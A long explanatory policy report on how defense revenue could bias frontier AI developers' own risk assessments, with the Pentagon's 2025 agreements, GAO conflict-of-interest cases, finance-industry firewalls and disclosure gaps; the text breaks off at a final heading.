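# Structural safeguards against defense-revenue bias in AI developers' risk assessments

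## What conflict are these safeguards meant to contain?

A handful of companies sell their most capable models to the US military and also run the tests and write the analyses on which the release of those models depends. Defense revenue, the money a developer earns or hopes to earn from armed forces and defense ministries, can therefore distort its judgment of how dangerous its own models are. Structural safeguards are rules and arrangements that limit this bias without relying on the integrity of particular people. Proposals include separating sales staff from safety staff, publishing the contracts, giving a board committee power over releases, bringing in outside testers (some with the power to block a release), and adopting an ownership structure with duties beyond profit.

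A conflict of interest arises from someone's position and doesn't imply wrongdoing. A judge who owns shares in one of the litigants has a conflict even if all her rulings are correct. It is an open question whether defense revenue has biased any developer's risk assessment.

### The sellers and their agreements

In the summer of 2025, four American AI companies signed prototype agreements with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the military's adoption of AI. They were OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). All four build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

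The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists a $200 million award to OpenAI's public-sector subsidiary. Four weeks later, *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) added three awards of the same value, to Anthropic, Google's public-sector arm and a firm named AIQ Phase LLC. AIQ Phase is almost certainly xAI's contracting entity, since CDAO (2025) announced the same day that its four partners were Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling. All four deals are "other transaction agreements", which Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes as a flexible but legally binding way to fund research and prototypes without all the regulations that apply to traditional contracts.

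The official notices describe the work as prototypes for "critical national security challenges" in both warfighting and office work. OpenAI stressed the office side when it announced its award: health care for service members and their families, data on programs and purchasing, and cyber defense. The contracts go further. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. In them, the companies agree to build tools to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses including warfighting, automated decisions, logistics and intelligence. The companies also agree to forecast the risks of their own future models for the Pentagon, and a later amendment places OpenAI engineers alongside military users.

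Google, OpenAI and xAI have since signed follow-up deals for classified networks, but Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026 over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September officials were close to moving all classified AI work off Anthropic's models.

### What a risk assessment decides

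A risk assessment is a developer's judgment, based on tests and analysis, of what harm a model could cause and whether its protections suffice. Staff give a new model batches of dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network or coaching a beginner through a laboratory procedure. They compare the results with a threshold set in advance, then decide whether to release the model as it is, hold it until its protections are stronger, release it only to selected customers, or keep it inside the company.

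The levels come from a safety framework, a published document in which the developer states which capabilities it tests for, which thresholds lead it to act, and who decides. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. Each company wrote the standard that the models it wants to sell have to meet.

Older safety fields divided this work differently. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. They distinguish risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will accept, from a risk threshold, the level of exposure above which someone must act. Starr held that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, and society's decision-makers should set the tolerance. For nuclear power he suggested an upper bound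 of about 100 deaths a year per million people, a number that outsiders could check and dispute. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over both roles, and that talk of an arms race with China has led them to accept lower safety standards for military uses. Their evidence comes from history and the companies' public positions, not from measurements of any company's test results. Their point about roles still applies if the race with China is more serious than they think.

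Developers both assess their models' risks and sell the models, and this double role is more awkward for military uplift than for other risks. Military uplift is the added ability to fight, target or build weapons that a model gives its user. If a developer finds that its model plans air strikes faster than a trained staff does, it has found both a danger and a selling point, whereas no lawful customer wants to buy a model's ability to help amateurs grow a pathogen.

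### Where a seller's interest can enter

An assessment is a series of decisions, and an interest in the sale could bias the outcome at each one without anyone falsifying a number.

The conflict starts with the choice of risk domains. Published frameworks have concentrated on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A developer that never lists battlefield targeting as a domain never has to report a result on it, and the test records don't show the omission. The choice of domains can also exaggerate danger. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the companies' risk forecasts have offered little evidence and lean toward risks that suit them, such as an arms race or human extinction.

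Next the developer sets the thresholds. Few are numerical measures like Starr's deaths per million. A framework may set a threshold at "significant" help to a "moderately skilled" person, which leaves the people who interpret those words to decide where it falls. A company can also revise its framework after seeing how its newest model performs. Because there may be good scientific reasons to do so, an outsider finds it hard to tell whether a revision corrects the framework or just suits the company.

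Testing effort matters as much as the line itself, because a score depends on how hard the testers tried. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance through better instructions, software tools, extra training or more attempts. Suppose a model completes a hazardous task on one try in five. If the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The same model would therefore score 20% with a team that allows one attempt and about 89% with a team that allows ten. Military sales add another gap in testing. When Anthropic announced its agreement, it said it would build prototypes fine-tuned (trained further) on Defense Department data. An assessment of only the public version would miss whatever that training added.

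Developers must then interpret the test results, many of which are ambiguous. Some tests contain errors, and two tests of the same ability can disagree. People tend to look harder for mistakes in results they dislike than in results they welcome, even when they are acting in good faith. If a high score would delay a sale, developers are therefore more likely to recheck it than a low one.

A sales deadline can affect a risk assessment most directly through its timing. Managers can cut testing from a month to a week to meet a customer's date, or test an early version of the model and assume the final one behaves the same way. They can also delay a reassessment until after the customer's contract is renewed.

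The last decision is which results to publish and in how much detail. Defense work gives developers legitimate reasons to withhold some, including military and trade secrecy. The Intercept received the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended February 2026 agreement with all its text redacted. Outsiders cannot tell whether such a redaction hides a weakness or an ordinary secret.

A developer with a military customer has a reason to understate a model's danger, because a high risk rating brings delay and restrictions. It also has a reason to overstate the danger, because a model that looks powerful also looks worth buying. No public study has measured a bias in either direction.

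### How large is the money?

Set against revenue, the 2025 agreements are small. Anthropic told investors on October 14, 2026 that its third-quarter revenue had reached $16.8 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. (The company's amended share prospectus later gave $16.956 billion, which changes nothing here.) The full ceiling divided by that revenue is

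$200 million ÷ $16,800 million = 0.0119, or about 1.2%.

Anthropic took in $200 million roughly every 26 hours. The 1.2% figure overstates the contract's share of revenue because it compares two years of possible payments with three months of revenue. Spread evenly over eight quarters, the contract's ceiling comes to $25 million a quarter, or 0.15% of revenue.

A ceiling is also only the most that the Pentagon may spend. At signing, it legally committed ("obligated") $1,999,998 to each company. The table compares all three sums with the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. It uses $10 billion for OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026 (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*) and $1.4 billion for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

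| Sum | Anthropic, Q3 2025 ($1.4bn) | Anthropic, Q3 2026 ($16.8bn) | OpenAI, Q3 2026 ($10bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ceiling, $200m | 14% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| One quarter's share of the ceiling, $25m | 1.8% | 0.15% | 0.25% |
| Obligated at signing, $2m | 0.14% | 0.012% | 0.02% |

When Anthropic signed, the contract's ceiling equaled about a seventh of a quarter's revenue (first column), so the contract itself was a much stronger motive in 2025 than it would be now.

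How much the Pentagon has actually paid is harder to establish. At the end of March 2026, the contract database HigherGov still listed $2.0 million obligated to OpenAI, but the parties had amended the agreement a month earlier and the listing may not include the new work. OpenAI also has smaller deals, including a $3.5 million agreement with US Cyber Command that HigherGov lists separately. Developers can also earn defense money through other firms. For example, Anthropic's models reached classified networks through Palantir, a defense software company.

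Anthropic's executives gave much larger figures in court statements in March 2026, when the company sued over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it. The head of public-sector sales expected to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Defense Department contracts, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. As the plaintiff, Anthropic stood to gain by showing large losses. Yet even $150 million is only about 0.2% of its annualized third-quarter revenue.

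### Why dependence may exceed the sums

Revenue from defense contracts is, by itself, a weak explanation for almost anything that Anthropic or OpenAI does. But there are three reasons to think that a developer stands to gain or lose more than the contracts themselves.

One source of the conflict is the prospect of future business. The Pentagon's budget request in 2025 sought billions of dollars for AI and autonomous systems, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025), although that figure includes drones and robots that model developers do not build. Anthropic projected in its court filings that its public-sector business would grow to multiple billions within five years. The low prices that developers accept in the meantime suggest that they value being government suppliers for more than the immediate revenue. GSA (2025),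 the agency that buys for the whole federal government, announced in August 2025 that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches for $1. The next month, xAI offered Grok at 42 cents per agency, in a deal that GSA (2025) called its lowest price and longest term to date.

Political favor is another source of conflict. In the same court filings, Anthropic's finance chief estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue were at risk from Defense Department work alone, and that the loss across the whole business could reach multiple billions. By these estimates, losing the government's favor could cost the company about ten times as much as losing its defense work. The damage spreads through other customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reported that Figma, which makes design software and built features on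 Claude, warned its shareholders that the blacklisting could hurt its own federal sales.

The federal government is also a regulator, so besides withdrawing its own business, it can restrict a developer's sales to everyone else. After it issued an order against Anthropic's models in June 2026, an analyst told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate before shipping its next model, for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order. A developer in that position has to think about how officials will react to a frank assessment. They might order it to hold back a model it describes as very dangerous, and those who want to use a model in combat might be annoyed to hear that it is too unreliable.

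Commercial pressure can also push a developer away from the Pentagon. When OpenAI announced its classified deal in early 2026, removals of the ChatGPT app jumped 295% in a day and downloads of Claude rose 51% over the same weekend, according to figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower cited by Quartz. Quartz adds that Anthropic's revenue growth came mostly from businesses, so the episode is clearer evidence of consumer sympathy than of financial gain. Still, a developer can gain customers by keeping its distance from the military, and that interest could also bias its judgment.

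Company-wide percentages also hide who in the company is under pressure. A contract worth 0.15% of revenue may be most of the annual target of the person who runs government sales. The contract's share of total revenue hardly matters if that person has influence over the chief executive in the week when the safety team presents its results.

### An invented case and five questions

This hypothetical example is not based on any real company's framework or test. Lab X has a threshold for military uplift. It gives volunteers without military training 100 planning tasks that normally require a staff officer. If they complete 60 or more with the model's help, Lab X classifies the model as high-risk and delays its release until stronger protections are in place. With the newest model, they complete 57. A $200 million defense contract comes up for renewal in three weeks, and the customer wants the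 new model. A second round of testing, with better tools and more attempts, would take five weeks.

With 100 tasks, chance alone gives the score a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 67. Lab X's head of safety can clear the model because 57 is below 60, treat the result as a crossing because the margin includes the threshold, or ask for the second round and miss the renewal date. A competent person could defend any of these choices. She and the head of government sales both report to the chief executive, and a good part of her pay is in company shares.

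Whether a safeguard would make any difference to her decision depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Who pays and promotes the judge? If the head of safety owes her bonus or her next job to someone who wants the renewal, she has a reason to prefer the first option. The same goes for an outside firm that hopes Lab X will hire it again.
2. What can the judge see? A reviewer who receives only the number 57 cannot know that the testers allowed one attempt per task, or that a military version with extra training exists.
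3. What can the judge stop? Someone may have the power to hold the release until the second round is finished, or only to write a memo advising it.
4. Who learns the result? The score might go to the chief executive alone, or also to the board, a regulator, the customer or the public. Each further reader makes a convenient reading harder to sustain.
5. Who can remove the safeguard? If the chief executive can dissolve the committee, end the evaluator's contract or rewrite the threshold before the renewal date, the protection lasts only as long as it costs little.

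## Can a firewall separate government sales from safety evaluation?

At Lab X, the head of safety and the head of government sales report to the same chief executive, and both gain if the government renews its contract. A firewall separates the staff, information, reporting lines and pay of two parts of one organization. A company can build or remove one without a new law or an outside partner.

### What a working firewall would contain

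What matters most is who the head of safety reports to. As long as the chief executive is responsible for both sales and safety, the head of safety works for someone with a sales target. Under a working firewall, a board member or board committee would hire her, set her pay and have the sole power to dismiss her.

Under a firewall, pay for the head of safety testing and her testers would not depend on sales. Companies can easily stop tying bonuses to sales, but AI developers also pay their staff in shares. Suppose a tester owns $5 million of stock in a company that gets 0.15% of its revenue from a defense contract. If the share price moves in proportion to revenue, the contract is worth $7,500 to her, which probably wouldn't sway her. But if offending the government would reduce the company's value by 5%, she could lose $250,000. Paying testers more in cash and less in shares would reduce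 their stake in the company's value. Requiring them to hold their shares for several years would at least keep the date of any one contract renewal from mattering much.

Limits on information would keep each side from learning what could sway it. Evaluators wouldn't know the contract's value or renewal date, and sales staff wouldn't see any scores until the assessment was final. The head of safety at Lab X would then decide whether a score of 57 warrants a second round of tests, without knowing that the extra five weeks would make the company miss the renewal date.

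She would also need a budget that nobody can cut during an assessment. It has to cover computing time as well as salaries, because managers can shorten a test by giving its machines to another team. When sales staff and evaluators have to talk, a compliance officer would sit in and keep a log, which can't stop a salesperson from applying pressure but leaves evidence for an investigator.

Finally, if the chief executive overrules her, she could send her written objection to the board before the release. Without that route of appeal, the firewall would still leave both government sales and safety evaluation under the chief executive's control.

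### Three classes of conflict in procurement law

US procurement law has dealt with this problem for decades, because federal agencies often hire firms to judge work in which those firms have a stake. The rules on "organizational conflicts of interest" are in *Subpart 9.5* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, hears protests from losing bidders. Its decisions sort the conflicts into three classes:

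- Unequal access to information: a firm learns non-public facts on one government job that help it win another.
- Biased ground rules: a firm helps write the requirements for a contract that it, or a sister company, may then compete for.
- Impaired objectivity: a firm gives the government a judgment that affects its own interests, for instance by evaluating its own work.

The classic decision on firewalls is GAO's *Protests of OCHAMPUS Contract Award for Managed Health Care* (1995), usually called Aetna after one of the protesters. A military health program was buying managed care in California and Hawaii for more than $2.5 billion. About five employees of a consulting firm, Lewin-VHI, did much of the scoring of bidders' costs. One bidder, QualMed, planned to give Lewin-VHI's sister company a subcontract worth about $183 million. The two sister companies drew up a plan to wall off the consultants,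 who would share no information with the subcontractor and earn nothing extra if QualMed won.

The agency approved this plan without checking its facts. The plan stated that the two firms shared no officers, but they had the same corporate secretary. It also left out that three of the four directors on their boards were the same people. In 1992, when the agency approved a plan for an earlier, smaller conflict, it had told Lewin-VHI to do all its work on the purchase "blind" where feasible. GAO found that nobody had scored any part of the affected proposal blind.

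GAO upheld the protests and concluded that no plan could have cured the conflict, although it had no evidence that the consultants leaked anything or favored anyone. It reasoned that a firewall may fix unequal access to information but is "virtually irrelevant" to impaired objectivity, because the interest belongs to the whole organization. Even if the consultants never spoke to the sister company and had no bonus at stake, their employer's corporate family would still gain or lose $183 million depending on their judgment. GAO gave weight to the subcontract's size, the firm's long-standing role at the agency, and how subjective the cost scoring was. It recommended that the agency terminate QualMed's contract.

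The reasoning still holds thirty years later. In GAO's *Castro & Company, LLC* (2025), the Federal Election Commission hired a firm for accounting support while one of the firm's employees was working in the commission's procurement office. The contracting officer kept that employee away from the bids and stored the documents in her own email account. GAO observed that these steps appeared to address unequal access to information, whereas the protester had complained of impaired objectivity. The winning bid was only about $1.8 million, so GAO does not reserve this scrutiny for large contracts. According to Ward & Berry's *Protests Based on Impaired Objectivity Organizational Conflict of Interests* (2026), GAO upheld three impaired-objectivity protests within six months.

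Firewalls work better against leaks. In a case described by the law firm Pillsbury, a contractor's team may have had access to a rival's data through its work on a Navy software system. GAO accepted a firewall and nondisclosure agreements as a sufficient remedy because nobody had shown a breach.

An agency can sometimes contain impaired objectivity too, but it needs a safeguard besides a firewall. *A Tale of Two Impaired Objectivity Investigations* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025) describes a case in which GAO accepted the remedy because the agency, which had no stake in the result, had documented its own independent review of the contractor's work.

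In January 2025 the Defense Department, GSA and NASA proposed replacing the current rules in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025). The proposal would define a firewall as a barrier against the unauthorized flow of information, with elements such as separate offices, restricted computer access and independent pay systems. Under the proposal, a firewall that only limits information may not be enough when a sister company has the conflicting interest. Contracting officers could still accept a risk of impaired objectivity, though not a risk of unfair competition, if the risk is manageable and the expected benefit outweighs it.

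Officials have since rewritten much of the FAR without adopting this proposal. Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45* reports that they left it out of the business ethics chapter they released in September 2025 and deferred it to a separate rulemaking. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Friday Flash* (2026) listed the first batch of formal rules in June 2026. That batch did not cover Part 9, which contains the conflict rules. The current Part 9 keeps the old subpart almost word for word and still forbids hiring a contractor to evaluate its own offers "without proper safeguards to ensure objectivity".

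### Does the reasoning carry over to an AI developer?

The FAR does not govern the 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, because they are "other transactions" rather than ordinary procurement contracts. Even where the conflict rules apply, they protect the government as a buyer of advice, while a developer's risk assessment also matters to everyone else the model could harm. The law is therefore an analogy, but a close one, because the agreements contain terms that resemble all three classes of conflict. The terms in the table come from contract documents The Intercept obtained, and the last column is an inference from GAO's reasoning.

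| Class of conflict | Matching term in the agreements | Would a firewall help? |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access to information | Developers may receive mission briefings, military test datasets and plans for future AI adoption | Yes, if the staff who see these don't work on later bids |
| Biased ground rules | Developers advise the Pentagon on its strategy for buying and using frontier AI | Partly; different staff could advise and sell, but for the same employer |
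| Impaired objectivity | Developers forecast the risks of their own future models for the Pentagon | Little, unless someone without a stake checks the forecast |

Safety evaluation shares the features that troubled GAO in Aetna. Interpreting a borderline score is as subjective as predicting health costs. Anyone assessing a new model also depends on the company that built it, which knows the model best, just as the health agency had come to depend on its consultants.

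The analogy is weakest on contract size, because GAO makes an exception for trivial conflicts and a contract that brings in 0.15% of revenue looks trivial. But in Aetna, GAO considered the dollar amount that depended on the consultants' judgment. It criticized the companies for disclosing the subcontract only as a percentage of their earnings, which made it look smaller.

GAO presumes harm once a significant conflict of interest exists, to protect trust in public bidding. This legal presumption doesn't show that firewalls have no effect on evaluators' conclusions. GAO can also tell an agency to choose another bidder, whereas nobody wants developers to stop assessing their own models. A firewall that removed half the bias would fail GAO's standard but still be worth having. Whether firewalls reduce bias is an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from Wall Street.

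### Two firewalls that regulators imposed on finance

Analysts at investment banks rate companies' shares for investors, while their colleagues earn fees by helping the same companies raise money. In April 2003, ten large banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges by US regulators and New York's attorney general that banking business had tainted their research. The settlement required most of the firewall measures that Lab X would need. Research and banking had to have separate reporting lines. Bankers could no longer influence analysts' pay, and senior managers had to set research budgets without regard to banking revenue. A lawyer or compliance officer had to chaperone many of the conversations between analysts and bankers.

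Barber, Lehavy, McNichols and colleagues (2006), in *Buys, Holds, and Sells*, counted the ratings outstanding at investment banks and brokers. "Buy" ratings fell from 74% of the total in mid-2000 to 42% in mid-2003, and "sell" ratings rose from 2% to 17%. The firewall can't explain all of this change, because share prices collapsed over the same period and the fall in "buy" ratings began about two years before the first new rules.

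A fairer test compares analysts whose bank does business with a company against analysts elsewhere who rate the same company. Kadan, Madureira, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, made this comparison before and after the reforms. Before the reforms, analysts with a conflict were more likely to give optimistic ratings. That difference disappeared afterward, but analysts with a conflict remained reluctant to give pessimistic ratings. Ratings overall also became less informative to investors, so the reforms may have made research less useful while reducing its bias.

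In *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017) compared banks that had signed the settlement with banks that only had to follow new industry rules with similar aims. Bias fell substantially at the banks under the settlement, but was strong at the others both before and after the changes. They attribute the drop to the settlement, which raised the expected cost of publishing biased research. If they are right, a firewall that an AI developer adopts voluntarily, with no regulator to enforce it, resembles the industry rules, which did not eliminate strong bias.

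Separation also made it harder to keep skilled staff. Guan, Li, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Regulations and Brain Drain*, found that star analysts at investment banks became more likely to leave the profession or join investment funds after the rules cut off banking money. A developer could similarly lose its best evaluators if it pays them less than its other researchers.

Credit rating agencies have a stricter firewall, but the evidence that it works is weaker. The agencies earn most of their money from the companies whose debt they rate. Since 2015, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule has barred an agency from issuing a rating if anyone who helped determine it also took part in sales or was influenced by sales considerations. Two enforcement cases show how such a firewall can fail. In 2020, Morningstar's rating business paid $3.5 million after the SEC found that its analysts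 had been marketing to prospective clients. In 2022, S&P paid $20 million over a 2017 mortgage deal. The agency had given the issuer preliminary feedback that contained a calculation error, and over four days its commercial staff sent the analysts a burst of messages pressing them to stick to that feedback anyway. The messages later served as evidence.

These cases show that sales pressure can cross a legal barrier and that written records help to catch it. They don't show how often it happens undetected, or whether the rule has made ratings more accurate. The rule's effect on accuracy is hard to isolate because Congress changed much else about the industry in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings after the act. Its data come from before the sales rule took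 effect, so they can't show whether the firewall works, but they suggest that raters who fear punishment may overstate risk.

### Who signs off at the developers

In their 2025 safety frameworks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all leave the decision to senior people inside the company.

OpenAI's testers report to a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, which makes recommendations that the company's leadership can accept or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can halt a release. At Anthropic, teams document a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether the safeguards are sufficient. Staff can anonymously report breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. At Google DeepMind, internal councils review and approve a response plan when a model reaches a warning threshold.

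So each company has some separation between the people who run the tests and those who make the decision. But this doesn't separate safety evaluation from government sales, because each company's top executives also answer for revenue. None of the three has publicly announced a barrier between its risk assessors and its government sales staff. They may have informal ones, and secrecy rules already restrict who can see classified work. But outsiders can't check an unpublished barrier, and the banks' experience gives little reason to trust one that nobody enforces.

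### Contract terms that bring the two sides together

No publicly known safeguard separates sales from safety evaluation, and the Pentagon agreements give the two groups reasons to work together. Under all four agreements, the developers' engineers and policy experts join military staff in "tabletop exercises", where they talk through simulated crises. The developers also brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform and where the technology is heading.

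The risk-forecasting term causes the most trouble for a firewall. The contract language cites the developers' "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and calls for their help in avoiding "strategic surprise". The staff best placed to help are probably those who already assess the company's models. If so, the company is selling its safety team's expertise and has a commercial interest in whether the customer is satisfied with the team's forecasts, and a firewall between safety and sales can do little about that.

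OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026 brings staff even closer to the military by letting engineers work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. These engineers help users, and no one has reported that they score models for release. But they would be an obvious source of information for the people who do the scoring, and they may come to share the military's priorities.

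The most disputed clause concerns how often a model refuses requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that one version of the expanded contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was an early Pentagon draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it.

The records leave some doubt about whether the document with the clause was the signed contract. The Intercept requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both parties on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of the version with the same number. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI,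 the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. Biddle reports that the Pentagon also denies agreeing to the clause with OpenAI.

Although the request was only a rejected draft, it shows the danger of separating the two sides too strictly. Refusals are one of the protections that a risk assessment has to judge. If a firewall keeps safety staff out of contract talks altogether, a sales team could agree to weaken a protection without their knowledge. Safety staff should therefore have to approve any term that changes how a model refuses, how it is monitored or which version the customer receives. They can do that without seeing the price.

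### Staff who cross over

People carry loyalties and contacts from one job to the next. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Army Secretary two months earlier. *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes his job as advising OpenAI's public and private partners on using AI for national security. At the Pentagon, he had pushed for a switch from custom-built to commercial software, the kind OpenAI sells. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor of information technology at American University, told Rogelberg that OpenAI hires prominent officials to strengthen its relationship and its business with the government.

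Nothing suggests that Driscoll favored OpenAI while in office or that he has any role in its risk assessments. He also reportedly clashed with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, which may limit his usefulness as a link to the current leadership.

Other moves come closer to safety decisions. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024 and became a member of the SSC. Caroline Zier, formerly deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, now leads OpenAI's national security strategic initiatives, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Despite that headline, the article doesn't describe her as having authority over the company's limits on military use. In the other direction, the Army Reserve commissioned Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief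 product officer, as a part-time lieutenant colonel in June 2025.

A former general may know better than anyone how a weapon could go wrong and may be less impressed by military customers, so a defense background doesn't necessarily make someone a lenient judge of risk. Federal law limits how soon former senior officials may lobby their old department, but it doesn't cover what they tell their new colleagues about a model's risks. A firewall could fill that gap by keeping former officials out of assessments that affect their old department during their first year or two at the company.

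### Evaluators who need to know the customer

A strict firewall could also make assessments worse. Suppose Lab X wants to know whether its model plans air strikes better than a trained staff. Its testers need realistic tasks, an idea of how well officers already do the job, and access to the software the model will run alongside. Much of this is classified. Testers who never deal with the military would have to invent the tasks, and might miss the model's real dangers and limits. The Pentagon agreements include mission briefings and test datasets, which are the material these testers would want.

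A firewall can separate facts about use from facts about the sale. To judge military uplift, evaluators need to know what officers will ask the model to do, but not the contract's price, its renewal date or whether military officials are impatient. A compliance officer can pass on the facts about use and withhold those about the sale, much as chaperones did at the banks. Embedded engineers could file factual reports of failures, refusals and unexpected uses for a separate team to assess. The company could also make these engineers wait before joining that team.

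For classified tests, a developer could set up a small group of evaluators with security clearances, reporting to the head of safety and funded from the safety budget. But the government, which is also the customer, decides who gets a clearance and who sees its data. It could therefore shut out an evaluator whose findings it disliked, and no internal rule could prevent that. Evaluators would know this and might soften their findings to keep their access.

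A developer could also hand the work where its conflict of interest is greatest to someone else. The rule proposed in the Federal Register would let a contractor pass such work to a partner without the conflict, if controls keep the contractor from influencing how the partner does it. In Lab X's case, a cleared outside team would run the second round of planning tasks and report the score, while Lab X supplied the model and technical help. Lab X would still have to give that team the same version of the model that the military will use and enough time to test it.

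## Does disclosing defense contracts reduce bias?

Outsiders have to trust that a company's internal firewall works, but disclosure would give them information they could check. If Lab X published its defense contract beside its risk assessment, readers would know that the company had $200 million at stake when it decided how to treat a score of 57. Disclosure is also easy to adopt, because the company can keep the same staff, contract and release decision. It is less certain that disclosure makes an assessment more accurate, and experiments on this question have had mixed results.

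### What outsiders can learn today

Public contract records show that a sale exists and roughly how large it might become. For OpenAI's 2025 agreement, HigherGov's listing shows how much the Pentagon had obligated, and the Pentagon's daily notices give the maximum value. These records don't show which version of the model the military received or which protections the developer changed for it.

Companies disclose some of this in announcements when they have a reason to. During its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Anthropic stated that the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, and that the company had been the first frontier developer to supply custom models to national security customers. In another statement, Anthropic dated its support for "American warfighters" to June 2024, a year before the $200 million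 agreement. Anthropic was defending its record of cooperation in both statements. In the first, it also said it had given up "several hundred million dollars" in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, a figure it had a clear incentive to disclose.

Developers also publish safety reports with their major models, which describe tests, results and protections but rarely name customers. When Anthropic introduced its Claude Gov models for national security agencies in June 2025, it said that they refused less often when handling classified material and had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. Readers can't tell from this how much less often the models refused or how they scored on the tests. Contract records name the customer but not the model version, so outsiders have no reliable way to match them with the safety reports.

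### Where the records run out

The 2025 deals are harder to track because they are other transaction agreements, which don't automatically include the reporting clauses of an ordinary contract. Federal law also lets the Pentagon withhold for five years certain business plans and technical information that companies submit in confidence when they seek such an agreement.

Sales through other firms are harder still to trace. The main contractor on an ordinary contract must publicly report its larger direct subcontracts, but the rule doesn't cover the subcontractors' own suppliers. It also exempts supply deals that serve many contracts at once, which could well include a defense firm's general subscription to an AI model. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, describes a $100 million Pentagon contest for technology to direct drone swarms.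 The team behind one successful entry, led by the software company Applied Intuition, plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken commands into machine instructions. Someone who searched federal awards for OpenAI's name would probably miss this arrangement.

Google and Amazon both resell Anthropic's models through their cloud marketplaces (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). An agency that buys Claude this way pays the cloud company, and the public record may list the purchase as ordinary computing.

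Classified work leaves the largest gap in disclosure. Toh and Ayoub note that defense bodies with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their AI spending, and that the military's inventories of its AI systems are secret. Reported unclassified spending alone covered more than 800 projects as of 2023. Nobody outside the government can tell what fraction of the total that is, so adding up every public record gives only a minimum.

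### What the lawsuit brought out

The Intercept obtained its 400-plus pages by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The documents came out about fourteen months after the companies signed. They contained terms the original announcements left out, including the joint exercises and the forecasts of risks from future models.

The government heavily redacted many pages. Later versions of the agreements added new items for the companies to deliver, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also withheld the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 2026 amendment. The released Google and xAI documents contain no such section, but this may mean little because The Intercept is still waiting for those companies' equivalent agreements on classified networks.

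The episode illustrates what voluntary disclosure covers. The day after it reportedly finalized its classified deal, OpenAI published a post that defended the agreement and insisted that its clauses prohibited domestic surveillance. The company later told The Intercept that the signed agreement also rules out directing autonomous weapons and making high-stakes automated decisions. The public therefore has OpenAI's description of the limits, but the section most likely to explain how anyone would enforce them is blank. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not answer questions about their contracts. The government made the redactions and may have restricted what its suppliers could publish, so none of this proves that the companies wanted to hide the terms.

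Freedom-of-information requests are also limited to records that the government holds. If Lab X's managers argued over a borderline score but never wrote to the Pentagon about it, no request would reveal the argument. Released records can also be unreliable, as shown by the dispute over whether OpenAI's "minimal refusal rates" clause came from a draft or a signed contract.

### What Anthropic told its investors

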